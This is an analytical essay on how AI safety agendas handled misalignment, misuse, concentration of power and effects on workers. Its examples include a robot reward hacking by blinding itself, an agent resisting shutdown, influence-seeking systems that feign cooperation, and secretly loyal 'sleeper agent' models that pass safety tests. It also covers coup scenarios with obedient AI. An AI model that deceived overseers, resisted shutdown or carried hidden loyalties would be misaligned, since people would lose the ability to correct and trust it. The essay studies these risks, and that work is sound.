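| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Central: "unintended and harmful behavior" | Set aside: "misuse of ML systems to attack or harm people" | Absent: nothing on who controls the systems | Set aside: "economic and social consequences of ML" | Absent: "policy" appears only as a related field |
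| Dafoe, 2018 | Central: systems "not fully aligned with human values" | Mentioned: "malware, and political influence campaigns" | Central: power shifts "away from publics, towards elites" | Central: "Inequality, Job Displacement, Redistribution" | Central: "who is entitled to make what decisions" |
| Christiano, 2019 | Central: "if we fail to solve intent alignment" | Absent: the harm needs no ill-intentioned user | Absent: AI systems gain the influence, not a small group of people | Absent: "People really will be getting richer for a while" | Mentioned: laws "optimized to seem like" they address real problems |

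Some of these marks are debatable. Dafoe gives inequality its own section but leaves it out of his four sources of catastrophe, so a stricter reader might mark it "mentioned". Such changes would not alter the overall pattern, which is that all five documents treat misaligned systems as central and only Dafoe's also treats concentration of power as central.

### Harm that nobody intended

Soares and Fallenstein started from the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A superintelligent system would therefore have reasons to take resources that people are using, and to resist anyone who tried to change its goals. In their example, a system designed to cure cancer steals what it needs, spreads robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnaps people as test subjects.

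Soares and Fallenstein's six research topics concern how an AI system should reason, accept correction and learn what to value. One problem they include is the shutdown problem. An agent built to finish a task has a reason to stop people from pressing its off button. If its makers reward it for shutting down, it has a reason to get the button pressed. Soares and Fallenstein wanted preferences that would make the agent shut down when somebody presses the button but give it no reason to cause or prevent the press.

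The puzzle assumes that the right person is at the button. Similarly, the agenda proposes that a system should learn the preferences of its "operators". A footnote adds that these could instead be the preferences of all humans or all sapient creatures, and that the learning problem matters whichever group one picks. The agenda thus treats whose values count as a choice that somebody can make later.

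Soares and Fallenstein warned that operators with total control over a superintelligence would face a moral hazard "of extraordinary proportions", and said that designers should consider systems that serve everyone. But they gave the matter one paragraph, in which they said they would largely leave the philosophical questions aside.

Amodei and colleagues wrote about much less powerful systems. They illustrated their five problems with a robot that cleans offices:

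- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot has to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, although its owners can't check every decision.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot tries out mopping strategies, and must not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
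- **Distributional shift:** the robot learned to clean in one kind of building, and its habits are dangerous in another.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called all of these problems accidents, which it defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote this definition as close to their own broad view of AI safety, but it is narrower because it covers only harm that the designer did not intend. Under this definition, there is no accident if a company installs a cleaning robot so it can dismiss its cleaners and the robot works perfectly, or if a government's surveillance system does exactly what its officials ordered.

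The only power the paper discusses is the machine's. One of its suggestions for preventing side effects was to penalise a robot for gaining influence over its surroundings, as measured by empowerment. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between the actions the robot might take and the state that results, or roughly how much an observer could learn from the result about which action the robot chose.

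Amodei and colleagues showed why the measure fails. An agent that can only press or not press a button has an empowerment of at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, even if the button cuts off electricity to a million homes. An agent that affects nothing else can still have the maximum score if someone nearby is writing down everything it does. They hoped that researchers would find a better measure. A similar analysis of the robot's owner would have needed a different kind of theory.

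### Why the technical authors stopped there

Soares and Fallenstein explained their choices most fully. They looked for problems that people cannot safely hand over to a smarter machine. They left out computer vision because an intelligent system would already have an incentive to improve its own vision. They included the design of systems that accept correction, since nobody should delegate that work to a machine with an incentive to deceive people.

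They also wanted topics that were tractable, uncrowded, and useful for aligned systems in particular. They considered program verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification, "absolutely crucial" for highly reliable programs, but left it out because many researchers were already working on it.

Concentration of power would have met some of these tests. Few people were studying it in connection with superintelligence, and nobody could safely leave the problem to a machine that already served a small group. It would probably have failed on tractability, because Soares and Fallenstein wanted concrete open problems that theorists could make progress on immediately. They had a formal statement of the shutdown problem but no comparable one for a coup by the operators.

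Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on "privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", but that their paper was about another class of problem. Near the end, they listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related subjects, gave each a one-sentence question and a few references, and called research on them urgent and promising.

Public discussion of AI accidents had concentrated on superintelligence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argued that this focus could lead to speculation that lacked precision. It looked instead for problems "ready for experimentation today" and suggested experiments. In one, researchers would train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and test whether it could predict its own errors on noisy or accented speech.

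A doctoral student in machine learning could begin that experiment within weeks, and other researchers could check the result. The technical agendas narrowed the subject to work of this kind in steps. They began with harm from AI in general, then selected harm from faulty design, and then selected the faults that a computer scientist could prove theorems about or reproduce in a laboratory. Each step had an ordinary professional reason, and each left out some questions about owners, workers and voters. The approach also had critics within the field, including Ngo (2026), whose *What just happened?* describes the paper as an early step towards alignment research that helped the AI companies build more powerful systems.

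### Jobs and governments

Russell and colleagues, by contrast, argued that research on making AI beneficial is interdisciplinary "by necessity", because it involves society as well as AI, and they put economics first. They asked which jobs machines would take over and in what order, and whether the resulting inequality would fall along lines of race, class and gender. They wanted research on the minimum wage, taxes, the social safety net and a basic income. They also pointed out that unemployment is different from leisure, and asked which policies could keep unemployed people from becoming unhappy and isolated.

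The contributors help explain this range. They include the economist Erik Brynjolfsson; Michael Osborne, who co-wrote a well-known forecast of which jobs computers could do; and Bill Hibbard, who argued with Yudkowsky in 2003 about public control of AI.

Economics, however, appears only among the short-term priorities. The long-term part, on systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, has four headings: verification, validity, security and control. All four are technical, although such systems would presumably affect wages far more than the software of 2015 did. Russell and colleagues did not explain why they left economics out of this part. It relies heavily on papers from MIRI, so the two parts may reflect the interests of different contributors.

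Dafoe did connect advanced AI with income inequality. Digital products cost little to copy, which favours a few winning firms, and AI greatly increases the range of products that can be digital. As machines replace workers, a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital. Capital is less equally distributed than the ability to work, so inequality rises. He expected labour's share of income to keep shrinking as AI approached human level.

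He also described how AI might remove old limits on rulers. Dictators have usually needed soldiers and officers willing to carry out repression, and autonomous weapons could remove that need. Cheap surveillance and lie detection could help a dictator find opponents before they organise. "Robust totalitarianism" comes first in his list of four sources of catastrophe, ahead of war between great powers, misaligned systems, and competition so harsh that everyone has to give up what they value to keep up.

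In the preface, Dafoe says he focused on risks because they are often more urgent than opportunities and markets are less likely to deal with them. He chose extreme risks because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave them priority, "such as many in the Effective Altruism community". He added that this did not necessarily mean extreme risks were the most important. By his own account, his audience, which included people who could pay for the work, shaped his choice of problems.

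### Christiano's two failures

Paul Christiano thought the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its makers, was probably wrong. He described two scenarios that might follow if people fail at intent alignment, or getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. He said none of the concerns was new.

The first story is about measurement. If a campaign wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, it can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob work out whether Alice would help create the society he wants, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning widens the gap between these tasks because it makes people far better at reaching goals they can measure.

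Institutions then drift away from their purposes. A company whose value is measured by profit eventually makes that profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce the number of complaints by suppressing them. People notice and correct some of these problems, but the corrections become too complicated for human judgement and so depend on the same kind of optimisation. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Human reasoning gradually loses its influence over society's direction, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

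The second story is about what training selects:

1. Developers search through enormous numbers of possible programs and keep the ones that score well.
2. Some of those programs may seek influence for its own sake. They score well too, because good performance is a good way to gain influence.
3. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem cooperative, seeming cooperative becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeker.
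4. Such systems stay useful while people could still correct them. During a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster, some begin to fail, the failures spread, and people can no longer recover.

Christiano was unsure how often training would produce systems that seek influence. One reason to expect them is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while only a narrow range of goals would match what developers intended. But developers improve systems gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right goal before it was clever enough to gain anything by pretending to have it.

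These stories are full of companies, police forces and legislatures, which hardly appear in MIRI's agenda. Christiano gave a technical reason for this. He assumed that many people would be using AI across the economy, which he wrote becomes less likely the faster AI improves. With a fast enough takeoff, he expected much the same failures to happen inside one laboratory.

Dafoe made a similar point when he wrote that questions about inequality, forms of government and public opinion matter less if human-level AI arrives within ten years. Both authors took social institutions seriously but thought the relevance of those institutions depended on how quickly AI would develop. A researcher who expected very fast progress could therefore have left wages out, whatever they thought about redistribution.

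### What the documents reveal about their authors' politics

None of the five documents states its authors' politics. Soares and Fallenstein worked at the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, but his remarks about his own libertarian past are not evidence of their views. Nor are they evidence of the views of Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, of Amodei and his coauthors on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, or of Dafoe.

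The subject matter isn't a reliable guide to a researcher's politics either. In Christiano's first story, corporations steal, police forces hide their failures and lawmakers deceive the public. A socialist could read it as an attack on the profit motive, and a libertarian as an attack on bureaucracy. Russell and colleagues treated the minimum wage as a research question and did not recommend a policy.

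Christiano's two publications make a better test, because he also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That 2016 paper left the economic and social consequences of machine learning to others. Three years later he wrote a post, half of which is about the decay of social institutions. His politics might have changed in between, but a simpler explanation is that the paper was meant to give machine-learning researchers something to test, while the post was meant to describe how the world might go wrong.

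The acknowledgements in Dafoe's broad agenda also suggest that some of the technical researchers were interested in political questions. Dafoe thanked Soares and Yudkowsky for comments, conversations or related work, and listed Amodei among the people he especially thanked. This doesn't show that the three agreed with him, but at least some of the people who wrote the narrow agendas knew about the broad one and helped with it. That looks more like a division of labour than a refusal to consider the subject.

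### Who was available to do the work

Dividing the work between technical research and governance requires enough people in both. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, recorded while he was still writing his agenda, Dafoe said that "almost a dozen" people at his centre in Oxford were working on governance. The finished agenda has nine numbered subjects, from forecasting AI progress to designing global institutions, so the centre had little more than one person for each. The last part covers what good governance of AI would look like, whose values should count and who should decide. Dafoe described it as the least developed part, both in his document and among people working in the field.

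Dafoe could name six organisations that did technical safety research, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain. These sources don't give the number of safety staff at each, so an exact comparison is impossible. But computer science departments and company laboratories were an obvious source of recruits for the technical agendas, and a paper on reward hacking could also advance a career there. A political scientist who wanted to study whether AI would strengthen dictators had no similar set of employers.

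Russell and colleagues had put economics at the top of their list, yet only two of the 37 projects that the Future of Life Institute funded in 2015 were about economics and labour. The funded research was evidently narrower than the agenda. However, economists outside AI safety were studying automation, so the shortage of economists within the field does not mean that nobody was doing the work.

### The same columns in 2025 and 2026

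Misuse is much more prominent in the AI companies' more recent plans. Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. It concentrates on technical ways to prevent the first two. Under the safety framework it updated the same month, OpenAI tracks whether its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI's own improvement. In the table's terms, misuse has moved from "mentioned" or "set aside" to "central", while wages and democratic control remain marginal.

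Government funding has followed a similar pattern. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on aligning and controlling AI systems. Its call for proposals includes economic theory, but as a source of methods for getting AI systems to behave well, such as incentive design, so economists can now get alignment grants without studying wages.

Individual researchers hold a wider range of views than these plans suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 specialists in 2023 and early 2024. Seven accepted to some degree the scenario in which a misaligned system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. Neglect of policy was one of the past mistakes they most often attributed to the field. The interviewer chose people partly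 for their diversity of opinion and could not recruit anyone from MIRI, so people who disagree with the traditional view are probably overrepresented.

The strongest call for research on distribution comes from people with a declared economic position. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) links AI safety with post-growth economics, which holds that societies should aim for wellbeing within environmental limits instead of ever more output. The paper argues that an economy out of line with human wellbeing seriously hinders AI alignment and worsens the technology's risks. It recommends research on the economics of human-level AI and closer ties between AI safety researchers and post-growth economists. This is what one would expect if prior beliefs about markets affect which problems people notice. But the paper also warns that AI could be a greater threat to human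 survival than climate change, so its focus on the economy did not replace concern about misalignment.

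## Was concentration of power neglected, and why?

Of the agendas written between 2014 and 2019, only Dafoe's made concentration of power a main topic, but the worry was older and more widespread. Emails between OpenAI's founders show that they started it partly because they feared one company or person might control advanced AI. The emails became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and through the company's blog, and a reader compiled them in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

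### What OpenAI's founders feared

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a distributed future seemed the safest. In the same email he proposed putting five people in charge: Musk, himself, Bill Gates, Dustin Moskovitz and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what to do when it was not obvious how. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

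The plan would have let many people use AI but given five people the final say over it. Neither man remarked on this tension. When they drafted OpenAI's public announcement in December 2015, both wrote that "in the spirit of liberty" the power of AI should not be concentrated. The following April, Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI because AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". Each statement fits both libertarian and liberal politics.

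Greg Brockman, another co-founder, said in March 2016 that distributing AI widely might keep people safe, because many agents with about the same capabilities could hold any one bad actor in check. But the founders had already accepted an exception in January, after a correspondent warned them that publishing their research could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the research, agreed that open publication would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should share the benefits of AI but become less open about the science as it got closer to building AI. Here too, how much control a small group should keep depended on how fast takeoff was expected to be.

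At first the founders worried about rivals concentrating power. Musk complained in February 2016 that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2017 the founders needed far more money and were negotiating a for-profit structure, so they had to consider the same danger in their own company. Musk wanted initial control but said his control would soon diminish. On a board of 16, he would appoint four members, giving him 25% of the votes.

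Sutskever and Brockman doubted that Musk would give up control. On 20 September 2017 they wrote to him that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence), whatever he currently intended. Musk had said that their greatest power was their ability to leave, but they answered that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual, so a resignation would no longer restrain him. They shared his fear that DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

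Musk broke off the talks that day. OpenAI (2024) said it had rejected his terms because one man's control of the technology would go against its mission. OpenAI published that account while Musk was suing it and running a competitor, so it had a reason to choose emails that made him look bad. But the September email is also awkward for the others. In it, Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. They also admitted that they had not pressed the question of control earlier because they expected their shares to be worth enough.

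In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with another project, and start assisting it, if that project shared its values, cared about safety and was close to building AGI, which would typically mean a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The two promises can conflict. If the leading projects join forces, they have less reason to cut corners on safety, but nobody of comparable strength remains to check the combined project. The second promise therefore makes sense only if that project's good values are enough without such a check.

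OpenAI's later statements leave the same gap. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that the company would resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few" and that key decisions should be made democratically, not just by AI laboratories. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman's alternative to control by a few companies is access for everyone, rather than competition among many providers. Under that plan, OpenAI could remain a central provider.

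### How little research followed

The founders responded to the danger by starting a company and arguing about its board. But for years the field did very little research on how somebody might use AI to seize power, or how to prevent it.

Grants give the clearest measure of how much attention concentration of power received. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced a $4 million programme on the subject in *New $4 million grants program!*, with a deadline of 15 September 2024 (Northwestern University, *How to Mitigate AI-Driven Power Concentration*). The programme led to 13 grants, averaging at most about $308,000 each (FLI, *Grant programs*). A year later, *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reported that this was the only public grant round on AI-enabled power concentration the charity knew of. The whole programme was worth about 1% of what Open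 Philanthropy alone had given to AI safety by 2023.

That comparison makes the neglect look slightly worse than it was. 80,000 Hours also mentions private funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Freedom and Fairness Tracks, also from 2024, both listed concentration of power as a danger. Some earlier governance grants paid for people, such as Dafoe, who considered it among other things. However, not all the FLI money went to studies of power. Among the projects funded under the Future of Life Institute's *Mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, one reviews laws on mass surveillance and emergency powers, and another builds software that would let data owners keep control of their data and charge for each query.

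Few people worked on the subject either. 80,000 Hours knew of "a few dozen people" at a handful of organisations, and even fewer working on it full time. In *New 80k problem profile*, Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile, said that people had not been thinking seriously about extreme power concentration for very long and had no agreed approach to it. A commenter whose team at Coefficient Giving funded career changes replied that the field had historically focused more on misalignment, and doubted whether that choice had held up. Both wanted more people to work on the subject, and calling a problem neglected is part of the case for working on it. Hadshar had also co-written the main paper on AI-enabled coups, and the commenter was giving a personal opinion.

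Scholars in other fields had started studying the concentration of power earlier. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz as dealing with AI and the concentration of power in a small group. The references in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) show that political scientists were writing about digital surveillance and autocracy by the early 2020s. So scholars had noticed the subject, but there was hardly any work on the extreme case, in which AI lets a few people rule without anyone else's help.

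### How AI could make a coup easier

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed treatment of the extreme case. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate.

In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson explained why this matters, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another, so each tries to join the side that will win. Plotters therefore need to make success look inevitable. They capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them, and the lack of visible resistance makes the claim believable. A tenth of an army can succeed this way even if most of the rest prefers the old government, because the loyal soldiers don't know how many others feel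 the same. After the coup, the new rulers still need society to function. Davidson mentioned a case in Ghana where discontent after a military coup led the new rulers to hand back power.

AI could remove both constraints. Davidson and colleagues identify three ways, each with its own safeguards:

| Danger | What restrains a leader today | What AI changes | Main safeguards proposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
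| Open loyalty to a leader | Soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders | AI replacements can be built to obey one person | AI must follow the law; several suppliers for military systems; no one person directs enough of them for a coup |
| Secret loyalty | A large conspiracy needs many people, any of whom may talk | One generation of AI can build the hidden loyalty into the next | Audits of models, training data and code; security that also binds senior executives |
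| Exclusive access to strong systems | Opponents have advisers and engineers of similar ability | A few people command a vast expert workforce | Several independent bodies get access; developers report capabilities and how they use computing power |

AI systems can become openly loyal to a leader without anyone plotting it. In one of the paper's scenarios, a country at risk of war buys robot soldiers in a hurry. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots will sometimes carry out illegal orders.

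A secret loyalty could spread as follows:

1. A chief executive replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that obey instructions.
2. The executive tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal, and no employee is left to object or leak.
3. That generation designs its successors with the same loyalty, including systems for the military.
4. The military systems pass their safety tests and act on the hidden loyalty only when the executive needs them.

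Davidson thought it might be enough for 10% of the machines to be loyal if the other 90% were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Forethought estimates that by 2030 one project with exclusive access to a human-level system could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies of it. Copies working around the clock would each work about five times as many hours as an employee, so together they would do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people. The estimate assumes that AI will need as much computation as the human brain to do the same work. If it needed a thousand times more, the copies would do the work of 5 million to 50 million people, which is still more than any company employs.

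Researchers had already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until a chosen moment. Davidson told AXRP that the best-known experiments were designed to illustrate accidental misalignment, not sabotage by a person. A saboteur is harder to defend against, because they can learn how the company tests its models and prepare the AI to pass. Davidson wanted experiments that vary what the attacker and defender can do. In some, the attacker might only be able to post text online that later enters the training data. In others, the attacker might edit the training code, with or without the defender seeing the edits. Security teams also concentrate on stopping thieves from copying a model, but this threat requires them to stop insiders from altering one.

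Machine-learning researchers already know how to work on technical problems of this kind. They can use the same tools as in alignment research, including interpretability and tests of a model's behaviour, and change only the assumption about who caused the fault. This weakens the excuse that concentration of power offered computer scientists no tractable questions. Soares and Fallenstein could not have run such experiments in 2014, but researchers could have begun some of them well before 2025.

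Davidson and colleagues also asked developers to write rules against coups into the documents that describe how a model should behave. Anthropic did so in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. One of its firm constraints forbids Claude to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the military or the economy. Anthropic reasons, much as Davidson does, that people who seized power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that Claude should refuse as a conscientious soldier or official might. The rule also covers requests from Anthropic, but Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the model, so outsiders need a way to check that a later version has not lost the rule or acquired a hidden exception.

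Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose. They hope leaders will agree to the safeguards early, while none can be sure that a coup would benefit them.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe how most people could lose power even if nobody stages a coup or otherwise tries to take it. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people deliberately control them, through means such as voting, boycotts and strikes, and partly because institutions can't function without human work. They think the second reason may be more important.

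Companies, for example, make coffee because customers will pay for it, and most customers earn that money by working. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work, by default the money goes to someone other than workers, and companies make what those people want instead.

Governments depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and obey the law. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. They compare a future state funded by taxes from AI companies with today's "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison supports only part of the argument, since oil states, like all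 existing governments, still need human police and soldiers.

The loss of influence could then feed on itself:

1. A company or government that keeps people in charge falls behind competitors that delegate to faster and cheaper AI.
2. As people earn less and pay less tax, companies and governments have less reason to consider them.
3. Automated police and surveillance make strikes and protests easier to predict and suppress.
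4. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace still more people.

In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but no longer decide anything important. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The safeguards against coups would help only a little, because an audit for secret loyalties would find nothing if every system did what its owner asked.

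Their argument also differs from the usual worry about concentration of power, because the power may end up with AI systems rather than a human elite. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios, which it says assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. It is fair to question that assumption, because chip factories and power grids depend on working institutions, and a society in serious decline might not be able to keep improving its AI.

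### How well does the case hold up?

80,000 Hours describes three mechanisms that could concentrate power: deliberate power grabs, economic forces that make a few people extremely rich, and "epistemic interference". People who can't find out what is happening can't organise against it, and they may come to rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them. *New 80k problem profile* calls epistemic interference potentially very important but says there has been surprisingly little analysis of how it would work.

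80,000 Hours also gives reasons not to work on the problem. A single developer would have no rivals to race and could take more care over safety. Publicity might inspire ambitious people to seize power, or lead everyone to try to seize it before somebody else does. Measures against one danger can also worsen another. For example, closer government oversight makes a coup by a company harder but may make one by officials easier. For now the charity advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, which is unusual advice for a problem it ranks among the world's most pressing.

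*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that a convincing account must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail. Davidson and colleagues can explain why correction would fail after a coup, since the plotters replace the people who would have attempted it. Their explanation is less complete for a company that is only very rich, because courts and legislatures would still exist.

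*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* examines how such corrections could fail. Governments have long divided their armed forces so that no one commander can seize power, and the paper analyses when dividing control over computers would work as well. It treats this as a hitting-set problem. Each way a government could recover control depends on a set of organisations. A hitting set is a group that includes at least one organisation from every one of those sets, so the group can block recovery completely.

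Buying from several companies protects a government only if its ways to recover also depend on different companies. Suppose it could recover through its courts, a backup data centre or officers who can disconnect the military's systems. A company that supplies all three could block recovery alone, however many other suppliers the government has, whereas three separate suppliers would all have to conspire to block it.

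### Political explanations for the delay

Libertarians and people on the left both had political reasons to study concentration of power early. A libertarian who distrusts government should fear a state with obedient robot police, and someone on the left who distrusts large companies should fear a company that owns most of the world's useful labour. Hibbard warned about both in 2003, and the transhumanist circles around the first AI risk writers included many people with each outlook.

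Libertarian trust in markets does not seem to explain the neglect. If it did, the field should have ignored companies but studied governments, and it produced little dedicated work on either, apart from agendas such as Dafoe's. The neglect should also have ended once libertarians were outnumbered, but liberals and socialists already formed a majority of LessWrong's survey respondents in 2011, 13 years before FLI's call.

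The research that eventually appeared does not divide along party lines either. Davidson and colleagues consider company leaders, heads of state and generals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) discusses corporate and state concentration together and expects similar results from both. Hadshar reports that some people worry mostly about the head of an AI company and others about a head of state. This difference might reflect their politics, but nobody has published both their politics and their answers.

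The people who turned to this problem came from the same tradition as the field's founders, and no change in their politics is recorded. Davidson said that Forethought hopes to succeed the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's old institute at Oxford, and AI-enabled coups were the first risk it focused on seriously.

Current events may have influenced the field's early members more than ideology did. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson on AXRP, said he had been lucky enough to live in countries without recent coups and didn't really think about them. Many of the early members could have said the same. By 2025 Davidson could point to Venezuela and Hungary, where elected leaders had dismantled checks on their power, and to commentators who saw the same happening in the United States.

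### Trust, dependence and the order of problems

Some of the founders expected the right people to build AI. Altman's five-person board, OpenAI's promise to assist a like-minded rival and Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* all depended on builders who would choose to share power. People who believed this could worry about a dictatorship and respond by trying to build AI first. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that the alignment community gave leaders who pursued power, above all Altman, the benefit of the doubt for years. But trust can't explain the whole delay in studying concentration of power, because by September 2017 OpenAI's founders did not trust one another with control and still treated it as something to negotiate rather than research.

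Dependence on the companies gave people a motive to keep quiet. Ngo writes that the alignment community hardly criticised AI companies until recently. When he revisited an old post that asked whether OpenAI's work might increase existential risk, he found that he had downvoted it, probably because he feared the community would alienate the company, where he later worked. He says there were very few other discussions of OpenAI's role before ChatGPT, the most notable being an early objection by Scott Alexander and a partial defence by Jacob Hilton. Even in 2025 Davidson advised people to talk about "system integrity" and "checks and balances" in many settings, because "coup" sounds like an accusation against particular people. This motive explains silence about company leaders better than silence about governments, since a researcher at OpenAI could have studied how AI might help a foreign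 dictator without offending anybody at work.

The belief that misaligned AI came first explains both omissions. If nobody can make a powerful system obey, nobody can use it to rule, and a would-be dictator will lose control of it like anyone else. Yudkowsky told Hibbard much the same in 2003. On this view, who controls AI becomes an urgent question only after somebody solves alignment. Kulveit and colleagues say that concern about misuse, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and about sudden action by misaligned systems motivated most work on existential risk from AI. Davidson says that many people have studied accidental misalignment but very few study deliberate sabotage.

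The timing also fits. Interest in coups grew after millions of people had bought AI systems that mostly follow instructions, which made it easier to imagine an AI that is both obedient and dangerous. But much else changed in those years, including the companies' wealth, so the timing alone can't establish the cause.

The belief was a weak reason for waiting, though. David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* what would happen if Sam Altman woke up a million times smarter. An AI that perfectly served its developer would produce extreme concentration of power, so solving alignment would create the problem that researchers had postponed. Laws and military procurement rules take years to change, so the work would have to start long before alignment was solved.

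The two dangers may even arrive together. Forethought notes that a leader might stage a coup with systems that only appear loyal, and then lose power to them. A commenter on Davidson's forum post *AI-enabled coups* argued that an attempted human takeover would make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust their AI with a great deal of power and could not easily use other people to supervise it. People who mainly feared misaligned AI therefore also had a reason to study coups.

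## Were effects on workers neglected, and why?

Many researchers studied how AI might affect work, whereas hardly anyone studied how it might help a few people seize power. But few of those studying work were in AI safety, so the question is why the field left the subject to others.

### Who did the research

The best-known estimate of how many American jobs computers could take over comes from an Oxford study, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013). Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They used those labels to train a statistical model on which features of a job make it hard to automate, then used the model to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. They estimated that about 47% of American employment was in occupations at high risk. This figure describes what engineers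 might be able to automate, and Frey and Osborne acknowledged that other factors decide whether employers actually do it.

Frey and Osborne thanked some of the early AI risk writers for their suggestions on this paper: Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Daniel Dewey. Dewey later co-wrote the 2015 research priorities, which put economics first. So people at the centre of the field knew the question well.

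The Obama White House soon took up the subject in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), and numerous other studies had followed the original estimate by the time Osborne and Frey published *Automation and the future of work* (2018).

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Korinek and Stiglitz argued that the main economic challenge of AI would be the distribution of income. They imagined people buying insurance before knowing whether they would be workers or inventors. Everyone would want cover against a machine making their skills worthless, and the winners would later pay the losers. Such insurance doesn't exist, partly because nobody can write a contract about a machine that hasn't been invented yet. A tax that compensates displaced workers does roughly what that insurance would do, so Korinek and Stiglitz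 consider it a gain in efficiency rather than interference with a free market.

Stiglitz had already argued for more redistribution in his 2012 book *The Price of Inequality*, and part of the paper's funding came from a project that the Ford and Open Society foundations supported. This is consistent with the idea that earlier beliefs and donors' interests steer economists towards certain problems. But Korinek and Stiglitz's interest in redistribution did not stop them from taking superintelligence seriously. They also devoted a section to superhuman AI, where they worried that more intelligent entities could take so many resources that ordinary people fall below subsistence.

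Researchers in AI ethics were more interested in what happens to people who keep their jobs. The AI Now Institute at New York University made labour the first of four themes in its second annual report, *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017). The report said that few jobs would disappear completely in the near future, and that the balance of power at work was the urgent, underexplored subject. Employers were using software to hire, schedule and monitor people, who often did not know how the software tracked them or why they lost their jobs. By 2019 the institute saw growing cause for collective action by people who work under algorithms (*Workers need to unionize to protect themselves from algorithmic bosses*, 2019).

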